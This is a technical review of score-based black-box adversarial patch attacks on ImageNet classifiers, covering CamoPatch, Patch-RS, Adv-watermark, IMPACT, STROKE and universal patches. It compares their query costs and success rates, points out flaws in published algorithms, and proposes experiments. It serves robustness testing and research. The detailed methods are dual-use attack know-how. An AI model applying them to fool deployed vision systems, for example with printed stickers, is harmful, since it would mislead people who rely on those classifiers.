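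The program can compute the distance without the classifier, but it still needs one query per child to check that the label is wrong.

For targeted attacks, Williams and Li replace the margin with the cross-entropy but keep the condition L < 0. Cross-entropy is never negative, so a program that followed the printed condition would never register a success or start to reduce the distance. The program should check the predicted label instead.

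The third and fourth decisions in the table also point to a practical weakness. The search accepts any negative margin, so it will tend to give up a comfortable margin for a smaller distance and finish with a patch that barely fools the model. Rounding the colours to the 256 levels of a standard image file might then restore the correct label. A tester can guard against this by rounding every candidate before querying the model, or by requiring a margin somewhat below zero.

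### Results on undefended models

Williams and Li gave each attack 10,000 queries per image on 1,000 ImageNet photographs per model. They also altered Patch-RS so that, once it had fooled the classifier, it tried to reduce the distance as CamoPatch does. The table gives the accuracy left after untargeted attacks, followed by the mean distance for the successful patches:

| Model | CamoPatch | Patch-RS | Altered Patch-RS |
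|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 10.0% / 0.08 | 15.9% / 0.67 | 15.9% / 0.45 |
| VGG-16 | 9.7% / 0.09 | 6.8% / 0.63 | 6.8% / 0.42 |
| ViT-B/16 | 8.0% / 0.09 | 19.0% / 0.71 | 19.0% / 0.68 |

The accuracies under attack are percentages of the photographs that the model classified correctly before the attack, so an accuracy of 10.0% means a success rate of 90.0%. The paper's tables also list each model's accuracy before the attack, such as 76.12% for ResNet-50. That accuracy is a percentage of all the photographs tested, so subtracting one from the other would be meaningless.

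CamoPatch's patches are much closer to the photograph than those of the altered Patch-RS on all three models. The altered Patch-RS can't get as close because it still sets every colour value to 0 or 1. Where the photograph is mid-grey, both values are 0.5 away, however many queries the search uses. The search can get closer only by matching dark areas with black and bright ones with white, or by moving the patch to a part of the image with stronger colours.

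CamoPatch's advantage over Patch-RS in how often it fools classifiers is less certain. It beat Patch-RS on ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 but lost on VGG-16. Williams and Li report that the VGG-16 difference was not statistically significant over ten runs. This is hard to reconcile with the spreads they report, which are well under a tenth of a percentage point if they are in the same units as the accuracies.

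The Patch-RS baseline may also have been weak. With the same budget and smaller patches, Yang and colleagues measured Patch-RS success rates of 92% to 94% on these three models, while CamoPatch reached 90% to 92%. The images and perhaps the model weights differed, but on these numbers the circles don't seem to produce wrong labels more often, and their clear advantage is in the distance.

The units of that distance are unclear. An ordinary Euclidean distance of 0.09 over 4,800 values would mean a typical change of 0.0013 per value, a third of the smallest step that an 8-bit image can store, so the figures must be scaled. If they are root-mean-square differences, 0.09 corresponds to about 23 steps out of 255. But Williams and Li also report an absolute difference of 0.11 for CamoPatch on VGG-16, and a mean absolute difference can't be larger than the root mean square of the same values, so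 at least one of the two measures must use another scale. The distances can be used to rank attacks within this experiment, but not to compare them with attacks in other papers.

### How many circles, and how long a run takes

Williams and Li chose their settings by testing 16 combinations on VGG-16, each with either 100 or 300 circles. The four combinations that lowered accuracy the most all used 100 circles. Williams and Li report no figures for 300 circles, but the fourth-best combination left accuracy at 12.9%, so every combination with 300 circles must have left it at about 12.9% or higher.

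They attribute this to the evolution strategy struggling with so many circles, and the query budget supports that explanation. About 8,000 of the 10,000 queries go to optimizing the content, which allows about 11 queries per number when there are 700 numbers to set, but fewer than four when there are 2,100. More circles could copy the photograph more closely, but the search has too few queries to place them well. Of the sizes tested for the random changes, a standard deviation of 0.1 worked best, and raising it to 0.3 increased the model's remaining accuracy from 9.6% to 11.7%.

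No run used fewer than 100 circles, so a smaller number might work as well. The nearest evidence comes from the *Art-Attack* experiments, where targeted attacks on three CIFAR-10 networks succeeded on 54–59% of attempts with five circles and 94–99% with 100. The mean number of queries fell from 1,142–1,223 to 893–1,089. Most of the improvement came between five and 20 circles. With triangles and rectangles, success levelled off and then declined as the number of shapes grew. Williams and Li suspect this is because they capped the circles' radius at about five pixels but didn't limit the size of the other shapes. Those attacks changed values across the whole image by at most 0.05 each, so their results don't establish the best number of circles for a patch that can be any colour.

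One CamoPatch run took about 440 seconds per image, or 44 milliseconds per query, on an RTX 2080 Ti, a consumer graphics card from 2018. At that speed, testing 1,000 images on a single card takes five days, and repeating the test with ten random seeds takes seven weeks. Gupta and colleagues measured 0.77 seconds per image for Patch-RS on ResNet-50, with a mean of only 1,557 queries, but they used a much newer H200 and processed many images together. Patch-RS took about half a millisecond per query, so CamoPatch was some 90 times slower. It isn't clear how much of this difference is due to the hardware and batching, but drawing the circles must account for some of it, because runs with 300 circles took longer.

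### Searching only where a watermark goes

Adv-watermark adjusts three numbers, the two coordinates of the watermark's corner and its opacity α. It blends each colour value of the watermark with the photograph:

new value = (α × watermark + (255 − α) × photograph) / 255.

Jia and colleagues keep α between 100 and 200, so the watermark contributes 39% to 78% of the colour. The search minimizes the probability of the correct label, using a method they call Basin Hopping Evolution:

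1. Choose a population of random positions and opacities.
2. Improve each candidate with a local search. Then jump to a random point nearby, run the local search again, and decide whether to keep the result. Do this three times.
3. Make a child that takes each of its three numbers from the improved candidate with probability 0.9, and otherwise from the original one.
4. Replace the original candidate with the child if the correct label's probability is no higher.
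5. Repeat from step 2 until the attack succeeds or reaches its limit of generations.

Step 2 is ordinary basin hopping, a method for escaping local optima. The usual acceptance test compares the new result with the previous local optimum, but the printed test compares it with the point where the jump landed. A local search never finishes worse than it started, so the printed test would always pass, and the program could replace a good position with a bad one.

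Jia and colleagues say that the attack needs only "a few queries", but they report success rates without query counts. The algorithm appears to need more than that. Each candidate goes through four local searches per generation, and a local search that nudges each of the three numbers once needs at least four queries. That makes at least 16 queries per candidate, plus one for the child, so ten candidates would use at least 170 queries per generation.

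The success rate depends heavily on the size of the watermark. Averaged over five university logos and five networks, it was 97% when the logo covered four-ninths of the image, 92% at a quarter, 79% at a ninth and 69% at a sixteenth. The smallest of these logos has about twice the area of a 40 × 40 patch. Patch-RS had a higher success rate, 79.5% on a ResNet-50, with a 20 × 20 patch about an eighth the size of the smallest university logo. Conference logos that covered roughly 2% to 3% of the image had a 60% success rate.

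Williams and Li tested Adv-watermark themselves, which provides a result with a known query limit. With 10,000 queries, it fooled ResNet-50 on 65% of photographs, VGG-16 on 68% and ViT-B/16 on 64%, far fewer than CamoPatch. Its distances were 0.16, 0.13 and 0.17, which are low for a method that never tries to reduce the distance, probably because some of the photograph always shows through. The distances also exclude the third of photographs on which the attack failed.

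More queries would probably not have helped much. Jia and colleagues tuned their search by trying 30 combinations of settings with one conference logo on ResNet-101. Success rates ranged from 56.2% to 60.0%, and nine combinations tied at the top, which suggests that they had found nearly every photograph on which that logo works at that size. With the small conference logos, plain basin hopping, which has no population, succeeded 47% of the time, compared with 60% for the evolutionary search. Without query counts, it is unclear whether the evolutionary search did better because it used queries more efficiently or because it used more of them.

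With so few parameters to search, a tester hardly needs an evolutionary algorithm. Trying a 56 × 56 logo at every eighth pixel in each direction of a 224 × 224 image, at three opacities, takes 1,452 queries. This grid search would be a good baseline for the evolutionary search.

A successful attack in such a small search space can show that a model is fragile, but a failed search shows only that the model withstood one logo. A patch with freely chosen colours in the same place might still fool it. The method also suits targeted attacks poorly, because the search can't adapt the logo's colours to the target class. Jia and colleagues define it only for untargeted attacks.

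### Do people notice the patch?

Williams and Li describe camouflaged patches as "difficult for both humans and computer vision systems to perceive". Their evidence for humans is the small distances and some example pictures, and they ran no controlled test with human viewers. Distance is a rough guide to what people see because it doesn't account for where a change falls. Brightening a square of clear sky by 0.06 leaves a visible edge, but the same change may be invisible in gravel.

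Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, showed 28 participants pairs of images, one clean and one with an 84 × 84 patch, and asked which was altered. Participants could also answer that both looked clean or both looked altered. Half the patches came from a standard gradient attack that could change each colour value by at most 16 out of 255, or 0.063, and participants picked out 94.5% of these. If CamoPatch's distances of 0.08 and 0.09 are root-mean-square values, its patches differ from the photograph more than these did.

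The comparison is inexact because the study's patches had more than four times the area of CamoPatch's, and the participants, who all had a background in machine learning, found them with the clean image alongside. Even so, the result is a strong reason not to infer from a small pixel distance that a patch is invisible.

The other half came from IAP, a gradient attack designed around human vision, and the participants picked out only 4.2% of them. IAP places patches in areas that are important to the classification but have a lot of texture. It penalizes changes more heavily in smooth areas, and it changes red, green and blue together to keep the hue roughly the same. CamoPatch could replace its plain distance with the same weighted penalty without extra queries, since the calculation needs only the two images.

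A score-only attack seems unlikely to match that 4.2%. Dutta and Zhang also built a version of IAP that estimates gradients from scores and uses a substitute model to choose where the patch goes. In untargeted attacks with 12,000 queries, it succeeded on 89% to 97% of images, depending on the network. Its patches scored 0.22 to 0.27 on LPIPS, a neural-network measure of how different two images look, where lower means more alike. On ResNet-50, the original IAP scored 0.12, and the gradient attack that people nearly always spotted scored 0.24. By this measure, the score-only patches are about as visible as the ones people spotted.

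CamoPatch was not part of that study. A direct test would show people one clean and one patched photograph and ask which is patched, without letting them call both clean. Guessing would then be right 50% of the time, and the result wouldn't depend on how willing each person is to call a picture patched. The tester should also show some patched photographs alone, since an ordinary viewer has no original for comparison.

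For watermarks, the question is instead whether people who see them find them unremarkable. Some studies of patches against object detectors have measured something similar, how natural the patches look to people. *Diffusion to Confusion* (2023) had 114 participants in its user study, which included ranking patches by naturalness. *Natural Adversarial Patch Generation Method Based on Latent Diffusion Model* (2023) used two surveys of 30 people each, on the grounds that no suitable automatic measure of naturalness exists.

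Jia and colleagues did not run such a survey, and the watermark's position could greatly affect its results. A university logo looks more out of place at 78% opacity across a dog's face than in the corner of a photograph. In a separate test on face recognition, they allowed watermarks only beside the face. An MIT logo a quarter of the image's width and height fooled the network on 62% of images, and one an eighth of the width and height did so on 54%. They did not run a matching test with free placement, so it is unknown how much keeping the logo off the face reduced the success rate.

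## Patches in several pieces: irregular shapes and strokes

Patch-RS, CamoPatch and Adv-watermark each put all their altered pixels in one place. An attacker who splits the same area into several pieces can cover a dog's eyes, an ear and its collar at once, but then has to choose the number, shape and position of the pieces.

The TPA baseline, an early method that can place several patches, comes from *PatchAttack* (2020). Later tests do not support the paper's claim that its reinforcement learning is much more query-efficient than random search. When Yang and colleagues let untargeted attacks change 1% of the image, TPA fooled a ResNet-50 on 51.0% of photographs within 10,000 queries, compared with 88.2% for Patch-RS.

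*Sparse patches adversarial attacks via extrapolating point-wise information* (2024) instead starts with a change to the whole image and trims it point by point until patches of the desired number and shape remain. The trimming needs no gradients, but a tester who sees only scores would first have to find the whole-image change with another attack.

Two newer methods search for the pieces directly. IMPACT evolves irregular patches, and STROKE paints thin bars.

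### IMPACT: evolving the mask and its colours together

One percent of a 224 × 224 image is about 502 pixels, and there are more than 10^1,200 ways to choose them, before giving them colours. Differential evolution performs poorly with so many unknowns. Yang and colleagues therefore use a compressed encoding, which describes the patches' shape, number, position and content with far fewer values than a pixel-by-pixel description.

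In phase 1 of the search, differential evolution optimizes the mask (the set of pixels to overwrite) and the colours together (see "Genetic algorithms and differential evolution: what each generation costs"). Each query scores a mask with its own colours, whereas Patch-RS tests a new position with colours tuned for the old one. In phase 2, an evolution strategy uses the remaining queries to refine only the colours, so it can't correct a poor mask from phase 1.

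IMPACT also merges nearby regions into contiguous patches with irregular outlines. Yang and colleagues added this step so that the patches could be used physically, because printing and attaching a few solid pieces is far more practical than doing so with hundreds of loose pixels.

The best available test of IMPACT is its comparison with Patch-RS, since Yang and colleagues ran both. With 10,000 queries, IMPACT's untargeted success rate was only 0.8 to 3.2 percentage points higher, depending on the model and patch area. In targeted attacks, the lead ranged from 4.6 points on VGG-16 to 37.8 points on ResNet-50, both with 2% patches. Yang and colleagues attribute the gain to optimizing all the patch's properties jointly. But IMPACT and Patch-RS differ in search algorithm, encoding and number of pieces, so this comparison can't show which difference produced the gain.

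### STROKE: adding bars, then replacing them

Gupta and colleagues represent each piece much more simply, as a filled, rotated rectangle in a single colour. Two numbers set its centre, one sets its angle and three set its colour. Its length and width stay fixed during the run.

In untargeted attacks, the bars are 24 pixels long. They are one pixel wide when the nominal area is 1% of the image and two pixels wide when it is 2%, so about 21 non-overlapping bars fill the area in either case. The search therefore sets 63 values for positions and angles and 63 for colours, whereas Patch-RS sets about 1,450 colour values for a square covering 1% of the image.

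The attack first adds bars and then replaces them:

1. Draw 25 random bars. Paste each one separately onto the current image and query the classifier.
2. Keep the bar that leaves the original label with the lowest probability.
3. Repeat until the bars fill the allowance, which STROKE measures as an average over all the photographs under attack (see "How to judge a reported query count").
4. Remove the oldest bar and try 25 random replacements. Keep the best replacement if it beats the bar that was there, and otherwise put the old bar back.
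5. Do the same for the next bar, returning to the start of the list after the last one, until the attack succeeds or the queries run out.

The two stages have different rules for accepting a bar. Suppose the current image gives "whippet" a probability of 0.84, and the best of the next 25 bars raises it to 0.85. If STROKE is still adding bars, it keeps this one. When it is replacing bars, it keeps a new one only if it lowers the probability.

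Filling the allowed area takes about 525 queries. A budget of 10,000 then leaves enough for about 379 replacement rounds, or 18 per bar. Targeted attacks use bars only six pixels long, so filling the same area takes about 84 bars and 2,100 queries. That leaves fewer than two rounds per bar with a budget of 5,000 and nearly four with 10,000. This probably helps explain why targeted success on ViT-B/16, with patches limited to 1% of the image, rose from 43.2% to 69.6% when the budget doubled.

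Unlike Patch-RS, STROKE has no schedule tied to the query budget, so a single run of 10,000 queries also gives the result for any smaller budget.

STROKE's published algorithm checks the predicted label only for the best candidate so far, so it can discard a bar that changes the prediction. Suppose the best candidate gives the original label a probability of 0.30 and the next most likely label 0.25. Another bar that gives the same two labels 0.32 and 0.35 would change the prediction, but the algorithm would discard it because the original label's probability is higher than 0.30. Checking the predicted label after every query would avoid this problem, as would using the margin loss.

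A similar problem occurs when bars overlap. The classifier scores the image with the replacement bar drawn on top, but the program later redraws that bar at the old bar's position in the drawing order, so the resulting image can differ slightly from the one that received the stored score.

### Which of STROKE's settings matter

Gupta and colleagues varied the settings one at a time in untargeted attacks with a nominal area of 2% and 10,000 queries. The table gives success rates and mean queries, with each failure counted as 10,000:

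| Setting | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: 24 × 2 bars, 25 proposals, random colours | 98.4% / 796 | 95.2% / 1,131 |
| 18 × 2 bars | 99.4% / 799 | 96.8% / 1,067 |
| 6 × 6 squares | 93.0% / 1,485 | 96.0% / 1,151 |
| Circles 6.8 pixels across | 96.8% / 742 | 96.6% / 744 |
| 10 proposals per bar | 95.4% / 913 | 91.6% / 1,239 |
| 50 proposals per bar | 99.8% / 948 | 97.2% / 1,235 |
| White bars only | 95.2% / 1,125 | 91.4% / 1,490 |

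White bars fooled ResNet-50 on 95.2% of photographs, even though they have no colours to optimize. Patch-RS, which searches for the colours of a full square, reached 92.4% in the same laboratory's tests. Random colours raised the bars' success rate by more than three percentage points on both models.

Gupta and colleagues conclude from the bar sizes that elongated shapes cover important regions more efficiently. On ResNet-50, 18 × 2 bars beat 6 × 6 squares of the same area by 6.4 points. But a circle of that area, 6.8 pixels across, needed half as many queries as the square despite being just as compact. Geometry can't easily explain such a large difference between two nearly identical shapes, so something else must have differed between the runs, perhaps how the program turned each shape into pixels. The squares' poor result is therefore weak evidence for long bars. Ellipses of the same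 area succeeded on 95% to 98% of photographs.

Trying 50 bars before choosing one raised the success rate on both models but took more queries on average. Trying ten lowered the success rate and also took more queries on average, so there is little reason to try so few.

The replacement stage matters most when the area is small. With 18 × 2 bars on ResNet-50, replacement raised success from 64.0% to 84.6% at 1% area and from 95.6% to 99.4% at 2%. This comparison favors replacement because the version without it stopped as soon as the bars filled the allowed area. At 1%, that takes about 14 bars, or 350 queries, while the full method could use all 10,000. A fairer control would use the leftover queries for fresh starts, with enough for more than 25.

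### STROKE and IMPACT at 1% and 2% of the image

The next table gives success rates and mean queries with a budget of 10,000. The IMPACT figures are those of Yang and colleagues, as Gupta and colleagues reprint them:

| Model | Goal | 1%: STROKE | 1%: IMPACT | 2%: STROKE | 2%: IMPACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Untargeted | 92.8% / 1,469 | 90.0% / 1,518 | 98.4% / 796 | 96.4% / 1,044 |
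| VGG-16 | Untargeted | 100% / 231 | 94.6% / 1,310 | 100% / 176 | 95.2% / 1,069 |
| ViT-B/16 | Untargeted | 95.8% / 1,106 | 88.4% / 1,652 | 95.2% / 1,131 | 95.0% / 1,157 |
| ResNet-50 | Targeted | 31.8% / 8,183 | 38.4% / 8,239 | 43.0% / 7,544 | 57.8% / 7,148 |
| VGG-16 | Targeted | 71.8% / 5,255 | 27.6% / 8,893 | 80.0% / 4,417 | 35.4% / 8,295 |
| ViT-B/16 | Targeted | 69.6% / 6,086 | 30.6% / 8,553 | 70.8% / 5,684 | 48.2% / 7,552 |

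STROKE's clearest win is on VGG-16. At 1%, it fooled the network on every photograph with a mean of 231 queries, which is enough to place only nine bars. Nine bars cover at most 216 pixels, less than half the allowance, so most of these attacks must have ended before the replacement stage.

Doubling the area didn't help STROKE in untargeted attacks on ViT-B/16, where its success rate went from 95.8% to 95.2%. The larger area makes the bars wider but doesn't add more of them. On ResNet-50, the wider bars raised success by 5.6 percentage points.

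IMPACT leads in targeted attacks on ResNet-50, by 6.6 points at 1% and 14.8 at 2%, but STROKE leads by 22 to 45 points on the other two networks. An irregular patch can hold a detailed pattern resembling the target class, which is difficult to build from short bars of a single colour. This may explain IMPACT's lead on ResNet-50, but it doesn't explain why STROKE leads on the others. Results on smaller images are also mixed. With 5% of the image and 5,000 queries, targeted attacks on ResNet-50 models succeeded 100% of the time for STROKE and 92.7% for IMPACT on CIFAR-10, but 80.8% and 90.1% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

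Most of this comparison is between results from two different laboratories. Their figures for untargeted Patch-RS differ by up to five points on the same type of network, so a two-point lead on ResNet-50 means little. The 44-point lead in targeted attacks on VGG-16 is too large to dismiss for that reason, although different model weights could account for part of it.

Gupta and colleagues also ran all three methods themselves, using the same photographs, hardware and way of counting queries. They did this only for untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 at 2%, with a budget of 10,000:

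| Method | Success rate | Mean queries | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| STROKE | 98.4% | 796 | 0.22 |
| IMPACT | 95.8% | 839 | 22.53 |
| Patch-RS | 92.4% | 1,557 | 0.77 |

STROKE leads IMPACT by 2.6 points, or 13 of 500 photographs. Its looser area limit may have helped, because STROKE can cover more than 2% of the pixels in a photograph that is hard to attack.

For other networks, their own runs compare STROKE only with Patch-RS. STROKE needed far fewer queries on DenseNet-121, DeiT-B and ViT-B/16. The gap was widest on DenseNet-121, where STROKE averaged 180 queries and Patch-RS averaged 1,387. These differences are much too large to come from the choice of photographs.

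### Where IMPACT's extra time goes

IMPACT took 100 times as long as STROKE in the matched test but used only 5% more queries. That works out to about 27 milliseconds per query for IMPACT and 0.3 for STROKE. Both query the same classifier, so nearly all of IMPACT's time must go to its own calculations, probably managing the population, decoding the masks and merging regions.

This matters to a model's owner, because testing 500 photographs takes less than two minutes with STROKE, about six with Patch-RS and more than three hours with IMPACT. It matters much less to an outsider who has to wait for a remote service. If each answer took a tenth of a second and the attacker sent one query at a time, an average attack would last about 80 seconds with STROKE, 106 with IMPACT and 156 with Patch-RS.

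Photographing an image may also weaken thin bars more than solid pieces. In a preliminary test, Gupta and colleagues photographed altered images with a Pixel 7 phone from 20 centimetres away and classified the photos with a ResNet-50. STROKE's untargeted success rate dropped from 99% to 46%, while IMPACT's dropped from 85% to 52%. Camera blur could easily erase a bar one or two pixels wide. However, Gupta and colleagues give no error rate for unaltered images photographed the same way, so the camera alone may have caused some of the wrong labels.

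### Fewer numbers to search, or more places to cover?

STROKE differs from Patch-RS in two ways that could each explain its success. It has about a tenth as many values to search, and its bars can cover several parts of the object. Most of the evidence from untargeted attacks favours the bars' spread across the object as the explanation, although Gupta and colleagues emphasize the compact search space.

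Croce and colleagues' scattered-pixel attack, which can change any 150 pixels, needed far fewer queries than an attack that colours a 20 × 20 square, even though its search space was much larger. With eight possible colours per pixel, the square has about 10^366 combinations of position and content, while 150 scattered pixels have about 10^578. Presumably a much greater share of the scattered solutions fool the network.

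CamoPatch is a useful comparison because it describes a patch compactly but keeps it in one place. It had no consistent advantage over Patch-RS in fooling classifiers.

STROKE's own results at 1% also favour spreading the pixels. Against ResNet-50, the 24 × 1 bars succeeded on 92.8% of photographs and the 18 × 2 bars on 84.6%. The thinner bars fill the same area with more pieces and twice the total length. They also require the search to set more numbers, about 126 instead of 84, so a smaller search space can't explain their higher success rate.

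Ran, Wang and colleagues, in *Cross-Shaped Adversarial Patch Attack* (2023), come closest to changing only the spread of the patch's pixels. They built their attack on the Patch-RS code but replaced the square with a cross. In their ImageNet settings, each of the cross's two lines is one pixel wide and 200 long, so the cross contains 399 pixels, one fewer than a 20 × 20 square. It therefore has about as many colour values as the square but reaches across most of the photograph. The cross raised success on ImageNet by up to 20% over earlier patch attacks and cut the mean number of queries by a factor of up to seven, though the average gain may be much smaller. The result suggests that a patch doesn't have to be in several pieces to benefit, as long as it reaches several parts of the object.

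Spreading the pixels doesn't improve the attack on every model. When Botocan and colleagues changed only 16 pixels, a solid square worked better than scattered pixels on two of their six networks.

A direct experiment would vary the spread and the number of values separately. It needs two new attacks alongside STROKE and Patch-RS, here with patches of about 2%:

| | One place | Several places |
|---|---|---|
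| Few values | Bars painted on a black 32 × 32 square that can move | STROKE |
| Many values | Patch-RS with a 32 × 32 square | The same square cut into sixteen 8 × 8 squares that move separately |

Cutting up the square adds 30 coordinates and keeps all 3,072 colour values, so the pixels spread out while the search becomes slightly larger. If the sixteen squares do nearly as well as STROKE, the spread explains most of the gain. If the bars confined to one square do nearly as well, the compact description explains most of it. All four attacks should use the margin loss, the same colours and the same area limit on every photograph.

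The tester should also run the experiment for targeted attacks, where the answer may differ because the patch has to imitate another class as well as hide the object. With 500 photographs and 10,000 queries per photograph, the two new attacks would use at most 10 million queries per goal. At the speed of Patch-RS in the matched test, that would take less than an hour and a half on one graphics card.

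## One patch for many images

The query counts so far are for patches fitted to a single photograph. A universal patch has to work on unseen photographs, at any position. It suits someone who prints a sticker, or who can't query the classifier on the final image. The search has to score each change by its average effect on many images, so each test takes many queries.

### The search on batches of 30 images

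Croce and colleagues search for 50 × 50 patches that make the classifier output one chosen label. To their knowledge, theirs was the first method to do this without a substitute model, a network of the attacker's own that stands in for the target. It works as follows:

1. Draw 30 training photographs and pick a random position for the patch on each.
2. Change the patch's content as Patch-RS does, paste the new version into all 30 photographs, and query the classifier on each.
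3. Add up the 30 losses, and keep the change if the total has fallen.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for 10,000 iterations with the same photographs and positions.
5. Draw 30 new photographs and positions and carry on with the same patch, up to 100,000 iterations in all.

The total in step 3 is the targeted cross-entropy summed over the batch:

L = −Σ log p_t(x_i), with i running from 1 to 30,

where x_i is the i-th photograph with the patch on it and p_t is the probability of the target label.

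Keeping the batch fixed makes the losses comparable. Suppose the current patch has a total loss of 150 on one batch and would have 165 on a harder one. If the search switched to the harder batch, it would reject a change that lowers the loss by 0.5 on both, because the new loss of 164.5 is higher than 150. Scoring the old patch again on every new batch would avoid this but double the number of queries.

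If the batch never changed, the patch could overfit to those 30 photographs and positions. Over the whole run, the patch is trained on 300 photographs, with one position for each. When Croce and colleagues' published code switches batches, it discards the stored loss, so it accepts the first change on the new batch even if that change makes the patch worse. This probably matters little, because with the paper's settings the squares are only two pixels wide by then.

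The summed loss can fall without any photograph changing its label. Raising the target's probability from one in a million to one in 100,000 lowers the loss by 2.3, as much as raising it from 10% to 100%. The search can therefore spend a long time on photographs that are still far from the target label, so a tester should record the success rate alongside the loss.

In the paper, the squares initially cover 5% of the patch, but the example command in the code's instructions sets this to 30%. The squares then start 27 pixels wide instead of 11, and single-pixel changes begin at about iteration 60,000 instead of 10,000. In the single-pixel phase, the code also passes a colour to a function that expects the dimensions of an array, which will probably stop the program with an error. The success rate printed at the end comes from the first training batch, so it doesn't measure how well the patch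 works on unseen images. For their published results, Croce and colleagues placed each patch at 100 random positions on each of 500 photographs.

### Results for ten target classes

The table gives average success rates over ten randomly chosen target classes. The random-search figures are also averages over three seeds:

| Attack | VGG | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Patch-RS | 70.8% ± 1.3 | 30.4% ± 8.0 |
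| Same loop with Square Attack's proposals | 72.9% ± 3.6 | 29.6% ± 5.6 |
| Same loop with SignHunter's proposals | 63.9% | 13.8% |
| ZO-AdaMM | 45.8% | 6.0% |
| Gradient attack with estimated gradients | 35.1% | 15.5% |
| Patch transferred from the other network | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Gradient attack with true gradients | 99.6% | 94.9% |

ZO-AdaMM estimates gradients from scores and keeps running averages of the estimates. Patch-RS beat it by about 25 percentage points on both networks. Patch-RS did about as well as Square Attack's proposals, so its starting pattern and single-channel changes made no clear difference here.

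Transferred patches, which the attacker makes with gradients on one network and applies to the other, hardly worked. This method needs no queries to the target. Croce and colleagues note that Brown and colleagues also had little success with transferred patches of this size.

With true gradients, the attack worked on nearly all unseen photographs, so effective universal patches exist for both networks, but random search often fails to find them. The gradient attack also trained on more varied data. Each of its 1,000 steps used 200 photographs with new random positions, whereas the random search used 300 combinations of photograph and position in the whole run. More variety might help random search too, but Croce and colleagues didn't test other batch sizes or resampling intervals.

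### Some target labels are much easier than others

Success depends heavily on the target label, especially on the ResNet. These are the results for Patch-RS:

| Target class | VGG | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Digital clock | 97.0% ± 0.5 | 92.5% ± 1.3 |
| Bluetick (a hound) | 85.0% ± 2.4 | 40.9% ± 19.5 |
| Rottweiler | 83.4% ± 3.9 | 44.4% ± 29.3 |
| Colobus (a monkey) | 80.1% ± 4.7 | 0.0% ± 0.0 |
| Lakeland terrier | 76.1% ± 9.7 | 12.2% ± 14.8 |
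| Waffle iron | 74.7% ± 3.7 | 18.6% ± 4.9 |
| Slug | 68.1% ± 4.8 | 44.2% ± 10.7 |
| Whippet | 52.7% ± 6.0 | 35.4% ± 24.0 |
| Polecat | 47.1% ± 32.3 | 15.0% ± 9.7 |
| Butcher shop | 44.1% ± 31.1 | 1.0% ± 0.5 |

A digital clock may be an easy target because its bright digits on a dark background suit a patch made of eight extreme colours. That doesn't explain the results for colobus, which reached 80.1% on VGG but 0% on the ResNet.

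The ResNet may still be vulnerable to colobus patches despite the 0% score. The gradient attack averaged 94.9% on this network. If it used the same ten targets, it must have scored at least 49% on colobus, even if it scored 100% on the other nine. All three random-search variants scored 0%, so trying another variant wouldn't have revealed the weakness.

Ten target classes are also a small sample of ImageNet's 1,000. The ResNet's average of 30.4% would drop to 23.5% without digital clock. Given the spread between classes, its average over all possible targets could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 50%. The ± 8.0 on that 30.4% covers only the variation between seeds.

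For some targets, the success rate depends almost as much on the random seed as on the class. If the ± figures are standard deviations, the best of the three Rottweiler patches on the ResNet must have succeeded at least 61% of the time, and the worst at most 28%. The average therefore understates what an attacker could achieve by making several patches and keeping the best, though each extra patch takes another full run.

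### The search takes 3 million queries

The main text of the paper gives a total budget of 100,000 queries. The appendix instead gives 100,000 iterations and adds that each one uses 30 queries. The code agrees with the appendix, since it passes all 30 photographs through the classifier in every iteration and never stops early. Counting one query per image, one universal patch therefore takes

100,000 × 30 = 3,000,000 queries.

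Croce and colleagues also count each patch that ZO-AdaMM tests as one query, so the 30-fold difference doesn't seem to give random search an advantage over it. The difference does matter when comparing universal patches with image-specific ones, or estimating how many queries an outsider would need. An attacker limited to 100,000 queries could test only 3,333 changes to a patch with 7,500 colour values, and the success rates above don't apply to that attack.

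A universal patch can still save queries if the attacker uses it on enough images. Let C be the cost of the universal patch and s its success rate, and let q and r be the mean number of queries and the success rate for image-specific patches. An image-specific success then takes q / r queries on average. On n images the universal patch produces n × s successes, so it becomes cheaper per success once

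n > C × r / (q × s).

Targeted 40 × 40 patches took a mean of 22,912 queries on VGG with a 72.7% success rate, and 30,290 queries on the ResNet with 55.6%. The number of images needed is then:

| Target | VGG | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Average of ten classes | 135 | 182 |
| Digital clock | 99 | 60 |
| Butcher shop | 216 | About 5,500 |
| Colobus | 119 | Never |

If the universal patch really took 100,000 queries, the averages would be only five images on VGG and seven on the ResNet.

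The rows for single classes are rough estimates because they use the image-specific query count averaged over random targets, and a class that is hard for one kind of patch may also be hard for the other. The comparison also favours the universal patch, which has 56% more area. Image-specific patches of that size would probably take fewer queries, so the universal patch would have to be used on more images before it saved queries.

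The universal patch looks much worse if any wrong label will do. An untargeted 20 × 20 patch made for a single image takes about 2,460 queries per success on VGG, so even a universal patch that never failed would have to be used on about 1,220 images before it saved any queries. A universal patch is also useful when the attacker can't know the final image in advance, because an image-specific search is then impossible.

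Stopping early could save queries. A tester could try the patch on 500 separate photographs after each batch, which adds 500 queries to every 300,000. An easy target such as digital clock may need far fewer than ten batches. But as with image-specific patches, a run stopped halfway isn't the same as one planned for half the budget.

### Little later work on ImageNet

Few attacks published since 2022 seem to have made universal ImageNet patches from scores alone. One of them, *BB-Patch* (Kumar, Gupta and Buduru, 2024), combined ZO-AdaMM with random placements and transformations of the patch. The patch lowered accuracy from 68.0% to 34.2% on a ResNet50, from 64.1% to 35.9% on VGG16 and from 68.2% to 35.9% on MobileNet, a smaller convolutional network.

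These results are hard to use for planning a test. Kumar and colleagues don't state the patch size or the number of queries. They also include no plain-coloured patch as a control, so covering part of the image may account for some of the drop in accuracy. The transfer results are also surprisingly uniform. The patch made on ResNet50 reduced accuracy to 34.21% on that network, 34.22% on VGG16 and 34.21% on MobileNet, even though VGG16 started about four points lower. Croce and colleagues' transfer results were not this uniform, although their tests were targeted.

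Another problem is that the printed algorithm adds the same constant to every value in the patch, whereas ZO-AdaMM should shift the values along a random direction. A program that followed the printed version literally wouldn't estimate the gradient.

An attack that needs only the predicted label is better documented, but it solves an easier problem. In *Hard-label Black-box Universal Adversarial Patch Attack*, Tao, An and colleagues (2023) made patches that cause a model to classify images of one class as another, on datasets with ten or 43 classes. They kept each patch in one chosen position. Using 240 queries per patch, they averaged 74% success on ten pairs of digit classes against models they had trained on two commercial services. The gap between 240 queries and 3 million suggests that the number of queries needed depends heavily on the range of images, labels and positions a patch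 must handle.

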